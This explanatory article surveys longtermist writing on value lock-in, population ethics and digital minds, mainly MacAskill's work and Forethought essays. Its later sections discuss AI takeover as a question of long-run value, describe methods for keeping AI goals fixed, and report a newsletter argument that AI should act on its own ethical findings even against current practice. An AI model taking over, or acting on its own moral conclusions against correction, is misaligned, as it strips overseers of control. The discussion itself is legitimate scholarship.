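# Longtermist views on value lock-in and digital descendants: MacAskill and others

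## Longtermism, moral change and the total view

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future, thousands or millions of years from now, is one of the key moral priorities of our time. It grew out of effective altruism, a research field and social movement that looks for the best ways of helping others. It reached a wide public through *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book by the Scottish moral philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill and his colleagues have come to focus on two possibilities. One is that advanced AI could fix a single set of values for as long as civilisation lasts, which they call value lock-in. The other is that most of the minds in a long future could be digital, running on computer hardware instead of brains.

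MacAskill co-founded the effective altruism movement and was an associate professor of philosophy at Oxford when the book came out. Much of the academic writing on longtermism came from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which ran from 2018 to the end of July 2025. Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas and Christian Tarsney all worked on population ethics or the long-term future there, and other staff wrote about digital minds. MacAskill has since moved to Forethought, a small Oxford non-profit that began work as a new team in 2024 and studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. Forethought's *About us* page lists him as a Senior Research Fellow.

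### The case for caring about the far future

MacAskill's 2022 essay for the New York Times, *The Case for Longtermism*, repeats the thought experiment that opens the book, in which you live every human life, one after another, in order of birth. The first life begins in Africa about 300,000 years ago. By the time you are the youngest person alive today, you have lived some hundred billion lives, which add up to about four trillion years, and spent 60 percent of that time as a farmer. Even if humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, about a million years, and world population falls to a tenth of its present size, 99.5 percent of your life is still ahead of you. MacAskill asks what you would want people to do today if you knew you were going to live all those lives.

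The argument has three premises: future people count, there could be an enormous number of them, and people alive today can improve their lives. To support the first, MacAskill imagines dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail. If a child will cut herself on the shards, he argues, it makes no difference whether this happens next week or in a century. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation he co-founded, MacAskill distinguished longtermism from "strong longtermism", the view that the long-term future is the most important priority. He defends the weaker claim in public because he is more confident of it and because the difference hardly matters yet. He guessed that society spends about 0.1 percent of its resources on safeguarding future generations, and said he would be very happy with 1 percent.

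In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review for *Utilitas*, Plant (2023) points out that helping future people does not follow as a key moral priority from the premises that they count, that there could be many of them, and that we can make their lives go better. The same premises hold for philosophers, yet nobody draws that conclusion about them. The sheer number of future people strengthens the inference somewhat, but only if we can improve lives on the same enormous scale. That is a causal claim, which needs evidence from history.

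### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill judges an event's long-run effect by how significant the resulting state of affairs is, how long it persists, and how far it was contingent on the event. He gave Michigan Public (2022) the example of large animals that early humans helped to wipe out, such as glyptodonts, which were armadillos the size of small cars. Significance is how much worse the world is, on average over time, without glyptodonts. Persistence is how long they are gone, which will be forever unless somebody recreates the species. Contingency is the share of that time for which the hunters' actions made the difference. If one band killed the last herd, but another band would have killed it a century later anyway, the first band's actions made a difference for only that century.

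MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, put this into arithmetic. Let T be the time for which the state of affairs lasts, given the event. Let ΔT be the part of that time which the event added, and ΔV the value which it added. Then:

- significance = ΔV / ΔT
- persistence = T
- contingency = ΔT / T

ΔV is the product of significance, persistence and contingency. In their worked example, a feature of the world would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. Without the event, the feature would be present only in periods 2 and 3; the event makes it present in periods 1 and 4 as well. Persistence is therefore 4, contingency is one half, and significance is the average value over the two added periods, (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5. The product is 9, which equals the total value of the two added periods, 1 + 8.

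Persistence multiplied by contingency equals ΔT. A moral reform that lasts a million years but would have come 300 years later anyway therefore counts for only 300 years. Most of the disagreement over the book's historical cases is about the size of ΔT.

### Was the abolition of slavery inevitable?

The longest of those cases is the abolition of slavery. Britain outlawed its slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act that gradually freed enslaved people across most of its empire. MacAskill reviews the reasons for thinking that something like this had to happen sooner or later.

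The first is economic. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abandoned slavery as it became less profitable. MacAskill rejects this, as do Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) and most historians since. At the time of abolition, Britain's colonies produced more sugar than the rest of the world combined, and ending slavery raised the retail price of sugar by about half. To get the 1833 act passed, the government paid slave owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the Treasury's annual spending, and it did not finish repaying the loan that funded this until 2015. Enforcing abolition abroad cost almost 2 percent of national income a year from 1807 to 1867. It is also unclear whether mechanisation would have ended slavery, since mechanised harvesting became widespread in the American South only after the Second World War, and many enslaved people did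 domestic or skilled work that industrialisation did not threaten.

MacAskill cites cases of regress against the idea that moral opinion simply improves with time. Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War, and slavery in China rose and fell between dynasties until its final abolition in 1909. He gives more weight to the historian David Eltis's suggestion that liberal ideas made abolition very likely, because people who believe in equal rights come under pressure to be consistent. MacAskill writes that it would be strong evidence for Eltis if antislavery campaigns had arisen independently in several liberal countries. France is the best candidate but fits poorly, because Jacques Pierre Brissot founded the French abolitionist society after meeting the British campaigner Thomas Clarkson in London, and Napoleon reversed the French abolition of 1794 after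 eight years. Societies can also tolerate inconsistency for a very long time. For example, the amendment that ended slavery in the United States still permits forced labour as a punishment for crime.

Christopher Leslie Brown, the historian on whom MacAskill relies most, argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the British abolition movement was close to an accident. The loss of the American colonies set Britons arguing about the morality of their empire and shrank the plantation lobby. A small group of Quakers, a Protestant sect, had been agitating against slavery for decades by then. MacAskill's favourite among them is Benjamin Lay, who staged guerrilla theatre to shame slave owners. Even after 1807 the outcome was uncertain. In 1824 the leading abolitionist Fowell Buxton would reportedly have been satisfied to see slavery end within seventy years. MacAskill does not fully commit to Brown's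 position over Eltis's. He thinks both have merit, and that on either view abolition was not preordained.

Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, finds this view at least implied in almost all current historical scholarship, though he notes that Brown stresses the contingency of the moment while MacAskill stresses the choices of activists. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Brown called the changes of the 19th century "very unlikely" and could think of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped being profitable. He also said that nobody can prove or disprove a counterfactual of this sort, and that the connection between abolition and the Industrial Revolution needs more study. He insisted that ideals were not enough by themselves and that abolition also had to look useful to powerful people.

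Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill tells a story of moral persuasion and leaves out the fighting. Toussaint Louverture and Lincoln never appear, the Haitian Revolution is mostly in endnotes, and there is little about older antislavery thought or the many cultures that did without slavery. This is a little unfair, since the book mentions the payments to slave owners and credits the Jamaican rebellion of 1831–1832 with helping to push Parliament toward abolition. Still, the objection damages the lesson MacAskill wants to draw. If war and revolt did much to end slavery, abolition may have been just as contingent, but Benjamin Lay is a weaker model for people who hope to change the future by argument and example.

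Plant questions how long the contingency lasts. He observes that in the movements for women's rights, gay rights and animal rights, many people had the same ideas at around the same time, which suggests a contingency of decades. Even on the generous assumption that the early abolitionists brought the end of slavery forward by 300 years, their achievement would be magnificent but still "disappointingly short-term" compared with a million years. Brown would dispute part of the comparison, because he traces the 19th-century women's movement directly to the campaign against slavery, and movements that descend from one another are not independent evidence. But Plant seems right on the main point. The history of abolition can support a claim about centuries, perhaps millennia, but it cannot show that a change in values would last as long as civilisation does.

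### Confucianism and the persistence of values

MacAskill uses China as an example of how long values can persist. Before the Qin state unified the country in 221 BC, Confucians competed with Legalists, Mohists, Daoists and others for the attention of rulers, and their success was far from assured. The Qin favoured Legalism, which called for strict laws and a strong state, and they suppressed rival schools. Their dynasty soon collapsed, and Confucianism became the official doctrine under the Han dynasty that followed. With interruptions, it shaped Chinese government and education for most of the next two thousand years. Civil service candidates were still sitting examinations on Confucian texts at the start of the 20th century.

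MacAskill sees a pattern here of "early plasticity, later rigidity", and he compares present-day society to molten glass that may soon cool and set. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, counts the pattern among the book's contentious claims. One dynasty's choice is weak evidence for a general law, and Confucianism eventually lost its official standing. Plant adds that people tend to think their own time is special, and that MacAskill has argued elsewhere against the idea that we live at the pivotal point of history. MacAskill expects the next period of rigidity to last far longer than the Han one because of advanced AI.

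### The total view and its rivals

Whether a lasting change is good depends on how one ranks whole futures. On the total view, one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more total wellbeing. For N people with average wellbeing Q, that total is N × Q, so a world can improve through better lives or more lives worth living.

Critical-level views count only the wellbeing above some threshold c, which gives N × (Q − c). Variable-value views make each extra person count for less as the population grows. They replace N with a function f(N) that climbs ever more slowly towards a ceiling. Take population A, with 100 people at wellbeing 10, and population B, with 300 people at wellbeing 4:

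| View | Value of A | Value of B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | 300 × 4 = 1,200 | B |
| Critical-level, with c = 2 | 100 × 8 = 800 | 300 × 2 = 600 | A |
| Variable-value, with f(N) = 100N / (100 + N) | 50 × 10 = 500 | 75 × 4 = 300 | A |

The ranking depends on the threshold. With c = 0.5, A scores 950 and B scores 1,050, so the critical-level view agrees with the total view again. MacAskill holds roughly this position. Because he is uncertain which moral theory is true, he officially adopts a low but positive critical level, which Plant treats as the total view for practical purposes.

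The standard objection to the total view is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A million people at wellbeing 0.01, with lives barely worth living, have a total wellbeing of 10,000, ten times that of population A, so the total view ranks them as better. MacAskill and 28 other philosophers signed a statement that this implication is not a decisive reason to reject a theory. Plant warns that many other philosophers still regard the total view as a non-starter. Rival views also have problems. With a critical level of 2, adding one person at −10 lowers the total by 12, while adding a hundred people at +1 lowers it by 100, so the theory ranks adding the one wretched life above adding the hundred mildly good ones. Variable-value views come close to ranking large populations by their average, so adding people with good lives can make a world worse merely by lowering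 the average.

Some philosophers reject the assumption that all three views share, that adding a happy person can make the world better in itself. MacAskill calls their position the intuition of neutrality. In *The Weight of Forever*, Wolfendale reconstructs one of MacAskill's arguments against it. A woman with a vitamin deficiency can have no child, have a child now who will suffer from migraines, or take supplements and later have a different child who will not. If adding a person is neutral, each child is exactly as good as no child, so the two children are equally good. But waiting is plainly better. Wolfendale is suspicious of this argument, and the first step is probably the weak one, because a defender of neutrality can say that having a child is neither better nor worse than having none, but also not exactly as good. Plant thinks the phrase "future people count" hides the whole dispute,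 because nearly all the people of the far future are hypothetical and will exist only if we act in certain ways.

### Where digital beings come in

The formulas above don't depend on what a mind is made of. A digital being is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have moral status, whether it is an AI or an uploaded human (a person whose mind a computer reproduces). A digital life at wellbeing 10 adds 10 to the total, as a human life at that level would. Digital beings without wellbeing add nothing in themselves, however intelligent or numerous they are.

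Whether digital beings can have wellbeing depends partly on what wellbeing is, a question Wolfendale notes that MacAskill leaves open. If wellbeing is pleasure and the absence of pain, a digital being must be able to feel to have it. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, having preferences might be enough, unless only the preferences of conscious beings count. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) treats the basis of moral status as unsettled for both digital minds and animals. It asks separately whether there are strong reasons to prefer humanity's continued existence to its succession by digital minds. The total view gives no such reason if the successors would fare at least as well, so anyone who still prefers humans has to appeal to something other than total wellbeing.

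## How AI could lock in values

The Han emperors could make studying Confucian texts the way to an official career, but they could not determine what officials would believe a thousand years later. They ruled through people, who die, are replaced by successors with different ideas, and sometimes rebel. MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as people, could end rulers' dependence on people. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed case for this view.

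### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues define global value lock-in as happening at a certain time if powerful actors might have adopted many different values before then, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. It can last until the civilisation ends, though they also count cases that last only millions of years.

The definition does not require change to be impossible. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord had described lock-in as making key aspects of a civilisation's future almost impossible to change, which raises the question of who is unable to change them. An AI built to dislike a certain reform might be perfectly able to carry it out but never do so. The looser definition, its proponents admit, does not distinguish a ruler who rashly locks in his current opinions from a society that has reflected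 for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows of but finds the term "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas one of his main worries is that people in power could change course and won't. Society could also keep changing. If either the US or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence, its government might change a great deal over time, but which of the two countries had become dominant could still matter in the long run. MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", by which he means effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change its expected value. These three conditions closely resemble contingency, persistence and significance.

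### Three steps to a lasting institution

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could preserve its values without loss, build AI that keeps pursuing them, and prevent anyone from disrupting it.

Writing preserves values poorly because, for example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds, either emulations of human brains or AIs that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders, and start them up whenever it needed a judgement. Digital error correction would keep the stored minds intact. Suppose that each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupted before the next check. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of error is about 0.03 percent, and with five it is about 0.001 percent. Redundancy can also protect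 computation with a modest amount of extra hardware. For a calculation of w steps, the extra hardware grows in proportion to log w, so going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles it. Copies in the same building would not fail independently in a disaster such as a meteor strike, so the institution would keep copies on several continents and eventually on other planets.

Even with perfect storage, an AI that runs a government has to keep learning, and learning may change its goals. It also has to start with the institution's goals. This is the alignment problem, which Finnveden and colleagues regard as unsolved. They think lock-in requires solving only an easy version of it. The AI need not be smarter than people, and it can be slow and expensive if the institution is strong enough to ban rivals. A founder might even accept an AI that only mostly shares his values, since the alternative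 is an indefinite succession of human heirs, who might share them less.

They propose several safeguards against later drift. The institution could restart the original AI for important decisions, and could brief several copies differently and have them debate. It could also reset working AIs to a tested state and assign supervisors who are less exposed to whatever might corrupt those AIs. If an argument reliably unsettled its AIs, a conservative institution could forbid the argument. At the extreme, it could halt philosophical and technological progress, so that even an incoherent set of values might last. The authors note that treating AIs this way could be a moral catastrophe if they have moral status, but an unscrupulous regime might do it anyway.

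The argument that an institution could withstand disruption assumes that it already has uncontested military and economic power, perhaps because most of the great powers set it up together. Natural disasters would hardly threaten it. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their worldwide damage by throwing up dust that blocks the sun, and computers can run on nuclear power. Coups usually need soldiers who join in or look away, and loyal AIs would replace the soldiers. The institution could even afford to have an AI watch each person. In 2022, it cost $10 an hour to rent eight A100 chips, which together probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain. The authors doubt that the institution would have to go so far, since it might be enough to keep others from acquiring extremely destructive weapons and from escaping to unclaimed parts of space.

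Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid. They are less sure about keeping AI faithful, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, which an institution could achieve by stagnating. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. These claims are about what well-resourced actors could do, possibly some time after AGI arrives. They do not claim that anyone will want to do it. Perhaps hardly anyone would build an institution they could not later change, or perhaps most people would arrive at similar values after enough thought.

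### A constitution enforced by AGI

MacAskill retells the argument with a constitution. In his example, one country, company or alliance dominates the world after AGI and wants its constitution to hold forever. It trains an AGI to understand the document and to aim to enforce it. It then lets this AGI run the country, or builds all military and police robots to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from building disloyal ones, and to consult the AGI in disputes. It stores the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in several places. As the AGIs that do the daily work learn and change, it reloads the original to check that their goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of having the Supreme Court interpret the US Constitution.

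Madison's ghost would need a long briefing before he could rule on a case about social media, and whoever wrote the briefing could sway the ruling. Briefing several ghosts differently would make the result less arbitrary, but some arbitrariness would probably remain.

Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, provided each could verify what the other's AIs would obey. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse point out that such an agreement could persist even if both sides came to regret it. A country could also bind itself irrevocably to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt it too.

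### Minds that do not die or disagree

Such a constitution might still govern people who hate it and who could push for change. Digital beings could remove that source of change too. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s being able to upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

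The example is not quite convincing because, as Finnveden and colleagues observe, people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict. A Politburo made up of copies of Stalin, each wanting to be in charge, does not sound stable. The end of ageing might also matter less than expected. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer without ageing. Immortality probably matters most when combined with AIs that have no ambitions of their own.

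Such AIs are likely to make up most of the new beings after AGI, and their makers will choose their preferences. MacAskill therefore expects the citizens of a future dictatorship to endorse it sincerely, so the regime would not need to spy on them. But the power to design minds could also lock in values in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually progresses because older scientists die and newer ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop once each generation can give the next its own moral views.

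A milder version of this could happen before AGI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a formal model in which the values that developers build into AI pull users towards a common centre. This reduces the differences between subcultures, even when users do not influence one another strongly, and can slow moral change across society. The model establishes a mechanism but does not measure how strong the effect is among real users.

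People may eventually be able to edit their own minds too. This would be easiest for digital people, whose beliefs and preferences are stored as code or neural weights. A zealot could make himself certain of his religion whatever the evidence. Some choices would be likely to last, because a person who has chosen to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting to, would not want to undo the choice. MacAskill thinks social pressure might lead ordinary people to adopt an unshakeable abhorrence of views their community rejects.

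### How likely lock-in is

A ruler could start without all of this technology. MacAskill describes a world government that can secure its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and uses those 20 to secure 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Rulers would have ordinary motives for starting. AGI could cause so much upheaval within a few years that they would want more stability just to survive. If they expected to live indefinitely, self-interest alone would favour keeping power.

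Finnveden and colleagues add that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually end up in one. Even at one in a thousand per century, the chance of avoiding such a state for a million years is less than 1 in 20,000. The argument is weak in assuming that the chance stays fixed, because a society that understood the danger could try to reduce it over time.

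Some path-dependence might arise even without a tyrant. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first can keep them, and the rule for dividing them up will shape the balance of power from then on. Star systems could be claimed surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. MacAskill estimates that the sun emits enough energy within minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond.

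Taking these mechanisms together, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how far the possible values spread around their average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 300 today, and that this century will settle only whether the average value of the future is 40 or 60, with equal odds. Both are 10 away from the present average of 50, so settling this removes 10², or 100, from the variance and leaves 200 for later centuries. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. If he is right, a civilisation that escaped both would still settle a good part of its long-run quality within a lifetime or so. He does not derive the figure from a model, so it is best read as a rough statement of his own confidence.

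### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson agrees with most of *What We Owe the Future* but not with its account of lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he objects that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal. Software is immortal too, but it changes and "consistently rots". The best reply is that an AGI-based institution could copy its staff, reset them and compare them with an original, which firms and nations cannot do with people. But software rots largely because the world around it changes, and adapting to such changes might make an AI's values drift. Hanson's analogy therefore has some force against an institution that pursues growth, but little against one that accepts stagnation.

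Hanson also argues that MacAskill's takeover scenario depends on "foom", in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it overpowers everyone else. Lock-in does not need foom to be feasible, since Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume only human-level AI and an agreement among most of the great powers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had already answered an earlier critique by Hanson in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021). Karnofsky conceded that technology seems less likely to remove competition between societies than to remove other sources of change, such as ageing. He thought competition might still end if the major powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if space settlements proved easy to defend.

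MacAskill's claim about the likelihood of lock-in is easier to challenge, because in 2025 he was still relying on an intelligence explosion in which even a small lead could soon become decisive. Anyone who shares Hanson's doubts about sudden leaps should think lock-in this century less probable than MacAskill does. Hanson's remaining point is that any ruler of Earth's civilisation would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. This is mainly an objection to the word "forever", since a billion years of bad values would still be worth worrying about.

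### Competition and value erosion

Hanson accuses MacAskill of mixing up two processes. In one, a single power with stable values takes over. In the other, many powers compete until the values that spread best become the most common. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, coined the term "value erosion" for the risk that competition will permanently destroy much of what makes the future worth having.

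Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, illustrates the danger with the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although probably few would have chosen it. Digital minds could evolve much faster because they are easy to copy and modify. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they might evolve to lack consciousness if it gave no advantage at work.

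Assadi thinks that a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage of defence over attack could each prevent such an outcome, and finds it hard to see what else would. Assadi calculates a minimum probability for the outcome by multiplying the chances that each of these three safeguards is absent, with each chance after the first assuming that the earlier safeguards are absent. If each chance is one half, the minimum is 12.5 percent. The calculation assumes that competition is certain to win if none of the three restrains it. That may be too strong, as many competitively disadvantageous practices survive today, but Assadi warns that they may survive only because this period is rich and fast-changing.

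The most promising reply is the strategy-stealing assumption, an idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power, then use that power for something better. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines where this fails in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025). A utilitarian can compete on equal terms with an AI that wants only paperclips. Both want to have resources left at the end, so they could even agree not to waste them in a race. The assumption fails against "locusts", Carlsmith's term for agents that value growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. A utilitarian who copied it would have nothing left to do good with, and the locust would not agree to conserve resources because it values consuming them.

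Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require somebody to stop such agents from arising or becoming powerful, but he finds the control this would require frightening. He is less certain than many that a locust world would be worthless, because its inhabitants would probably have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might well be conscious.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of global value lock-in also covers a world where competition leaves only locusts in power. So letting competition run unrestrained doesn't guarantee that the world avoids lock-in. But a world government strong enough to restrain competition would make takeover easier. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warned that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might make it more stable.

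### Keeping options open

In a passage quoted in Schliesser's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill writes that if lock-in is coming either way, the values that guide the future should at least be open-minded and "morally exploratory", but that removing the risk altogether would be even better. He recommends free speech, more cultural and political experiments, and perhaps international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Schliesser finds the sentiment generous but politically obtuse, because MacAskill pays so little attention to individual conscience.

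The most ambitious proposal is the long reflection, which MacAskill and Ord have promoted. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then debate what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. Suggested lengths range from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill told the Dwarkesh Podcast that good moral arguments are only a "weak force" on what people believe, and the long reflection would give those arguments time to change people's minds.

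In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), Hanson objects that small choices add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. He argues that stopping such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. He also argues that people would get used to a static world of discussion, and that if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Robin Hanson on the long reflection*, traces the dispute to a difference in values, since Hanson does not aim at a future that is good by present human standards. This may explain why he sees so little to gain from a long reflection, but it does not answer his objection that a small group could prolong it.

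MacAskill's more recent proposals, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), are easier to start on. He suggests delaying the settlement of space, slowing the intelligence explosion and writing expiry dates into major new laws and institutions. Thomas Jefferson likewise thought that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, which definitive ones replaced nine years later. Laws could also expire after a certain amount of computation, which might suit a society of fast digital minds better than a calendar date. MacAskill thinks temporary rules are especially suitable where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with the rights of AIs.

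Waiting can mean missing useful deals, though. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while the outcome is uncertain, much as a homeowner has to buy insurance before lightning strikes. MacAskill would rather have 80 percent of a very large pie than an 80 percent chance of all of it. Two countries racing to build superintelligence might both agree to share for the same reason, but the agreement would mean little if the winner could let it expire.

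MacAskill now brings many of these ideas together under the name viatopia. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines it as a stage from which society is heading towards a near-best future, meaning one with at least 90 percent of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. Society can aim for viatopia without yet knowing what that future will be, just as a teenager who has little idea what to do with her life can still see that a good education will keep her options open. MacAskill prefers this approach to utopianism because earlier utopias look dystopian now and ours would probably horrify our descendants. He also thinks solving urgent problems one at a time is not enough, because it gives no guidance on whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. His provisional list of ingredients includes material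 abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe and public deliberation in which better arguments win out over time.

The list also includes both a wide range of possible futures and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. MacAskill had called this the lock-in paradox in *What We Owe the Future*, because a society may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest institutions that are stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. They admit that this might require some of the same procedures as locking in a creed. Hanson's strongest objection applies here, since he thinks MacAskill underrates the danger of any central power that can regulate competition and promote deliberation. MacAskill would spread power across a coalition of democracies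 or a fully global project, but somebody would still have to enforce the rules that keep it spread out. Expiry dates raise the same problem. A clause that makes a law lapse after 20 years protects later generations only if the people in power cannot delete it, and if nobody can ever delete it, the clause is itself a permanent law.

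## Whether a digital civilisation counts as survival

A constitution that AGI enforces could outlast the people who wrote it, and might one day govern a civilisation with no humans in it. Whether humanity would then have survived depends on the definition of extinction. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction as an outcome in which the human population falls to zero and "is not replaced with a morally valuable successor". They give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1, and value other futures by comparing them with gambles between the two. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between them.

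On this definition, survival depends on how valuable the successor is. Humanity is extinct if everyone dies and the only machines left make paperclips, but not if AIs with rich and happy lives carry on, in which case the future might even score close to 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this, writing that AI systems running society could reach a near-best future if they found the right moral view and acted on it. Biological descent is not enough for survival, because humans would also count as extinct if they slowly evolved into creatures whose lives had no moral value.

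### What would be lost if humans died out

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill uses "extinction" in the ordinary sense of humans dying out. He thinks that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point raises the chance of there being any civilisation in our part of the universe by much less than one point, because another species or aliens might replace us. If most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50 percent, since Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If no other mammals survived, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our region at around 50 percent.

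If both chances are exactly 50 percent, the chance that nobody replaces us is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. So if the replacements were as good as a human civilisation, only a quarter of the apparent loss would remain. If a human civilisation is worth 1 and a replacement is worth r, the expected loss is 1 − 0.75r. If the catastrophe killed all life on Earth, only aliens could replace us, and the expected loss would be 1 − 0.5r.

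| Value of replacements (r) | Loss if other mammals survive | Loss if all life on Earth dies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 75% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | −50% | 0% |

A negative loss means that extinction would improve the long-run future, so anyone who thinks that preventing extinction improves it must believe that the replacements would not be much better than we are. In the middle column, the loss is zero when the replacement civilisation is one third better than ours.

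The two probabilities are guesses, and MacAskill notes that whatever killed off humanity would probably threaten other species' chances too. For readers who doubt that anyone can predict the quality of a distant civilisation, he offers the assumption that replacements would be equally good, but he suspects that most people would expect aliens to do worse.

### AI takeover as a question of value

Forethought's essay on path-dependence points out that an AI which disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. It would plausibly keep aliens out too. The long-run loss is then 1 − a, where a is the value of the AI civilisation on a scale where the future without a takeover is worth 1. If a is 0, all the long-run value is lost, which is four times as bad as a plague that kills every human but leaves room for equally good replacements. If a is 0.75, the takeover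 and the plague are equally bad. If a is 1, the long-run future loses nothing, however terrible the takeover is for the people who live through it.

To call AI takeover bad for the long-run future, one must therefore judge that the AI civilisation would be worse than the human one, not just that civilisation is better than an empty universe. MacAskill expects most readers to make that judgement, but he thinks it commits them to more than they realise. Some longtermists work to prevent AI takeover while holding that nobody can predict which surviving civilisations would be better than others. If they can compare AI rule with human rule, he sees no strong reason why they could not also compare a US-dominated world with a China-dominated one.

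One could argue that human-run futures resemble one another far more than they resemble AI-run ones. MacAskill answers that human-run futures probably still differ dramatically in value. His answer is only partly successful, because a large difference is of little use to anyone who cannot tell in advance which future is better.

How bad an AI takeover would be depends heavily on the AI's values. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill imagines an AI that cares about people to some degree. It might take power without violence, leave humans a flourishing society on Earth and keep the resources outside the solar system for itself. It could turn those resources into paperclips or use them to simulate the torture of its enemies, but it could also build a civilisation that flourished in its own alien way. MacAskill therefore wants researchers to work on giving AI good values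 as well as keeping it under control. Good values would help if control failed, or if a pandemic killed everyone and AI carried on alone.

These aims conflict to some extent, since an AI that acts on its own moral conclusions is harder to correct. Developers also want models whose moral judgements are predictable. A contributor to Forethought's newsletter nevertheless argues that if humans hand over to AI, they should choose AI that thinks deeply about ethics and acts on its findings, even where these differ from current practice. Otherwise the AIs might lock in the moral beliefs of the 21st century.

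A low estimate of the harm from takeover would not make takeover less likely. *My take on What We Owe the Future* (elifland, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised MacAskill's book for underestimating the risk of takeover.

### Why digital minds might fare better than humans

A digital civilisation could also be worth more than a human one. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that gains more from any sacrifice than others lose by it. Shulman and Bostrom argue that people may be able to build such beings, and they describe nine ways to do it so that their case doesn't depend on any one of them.

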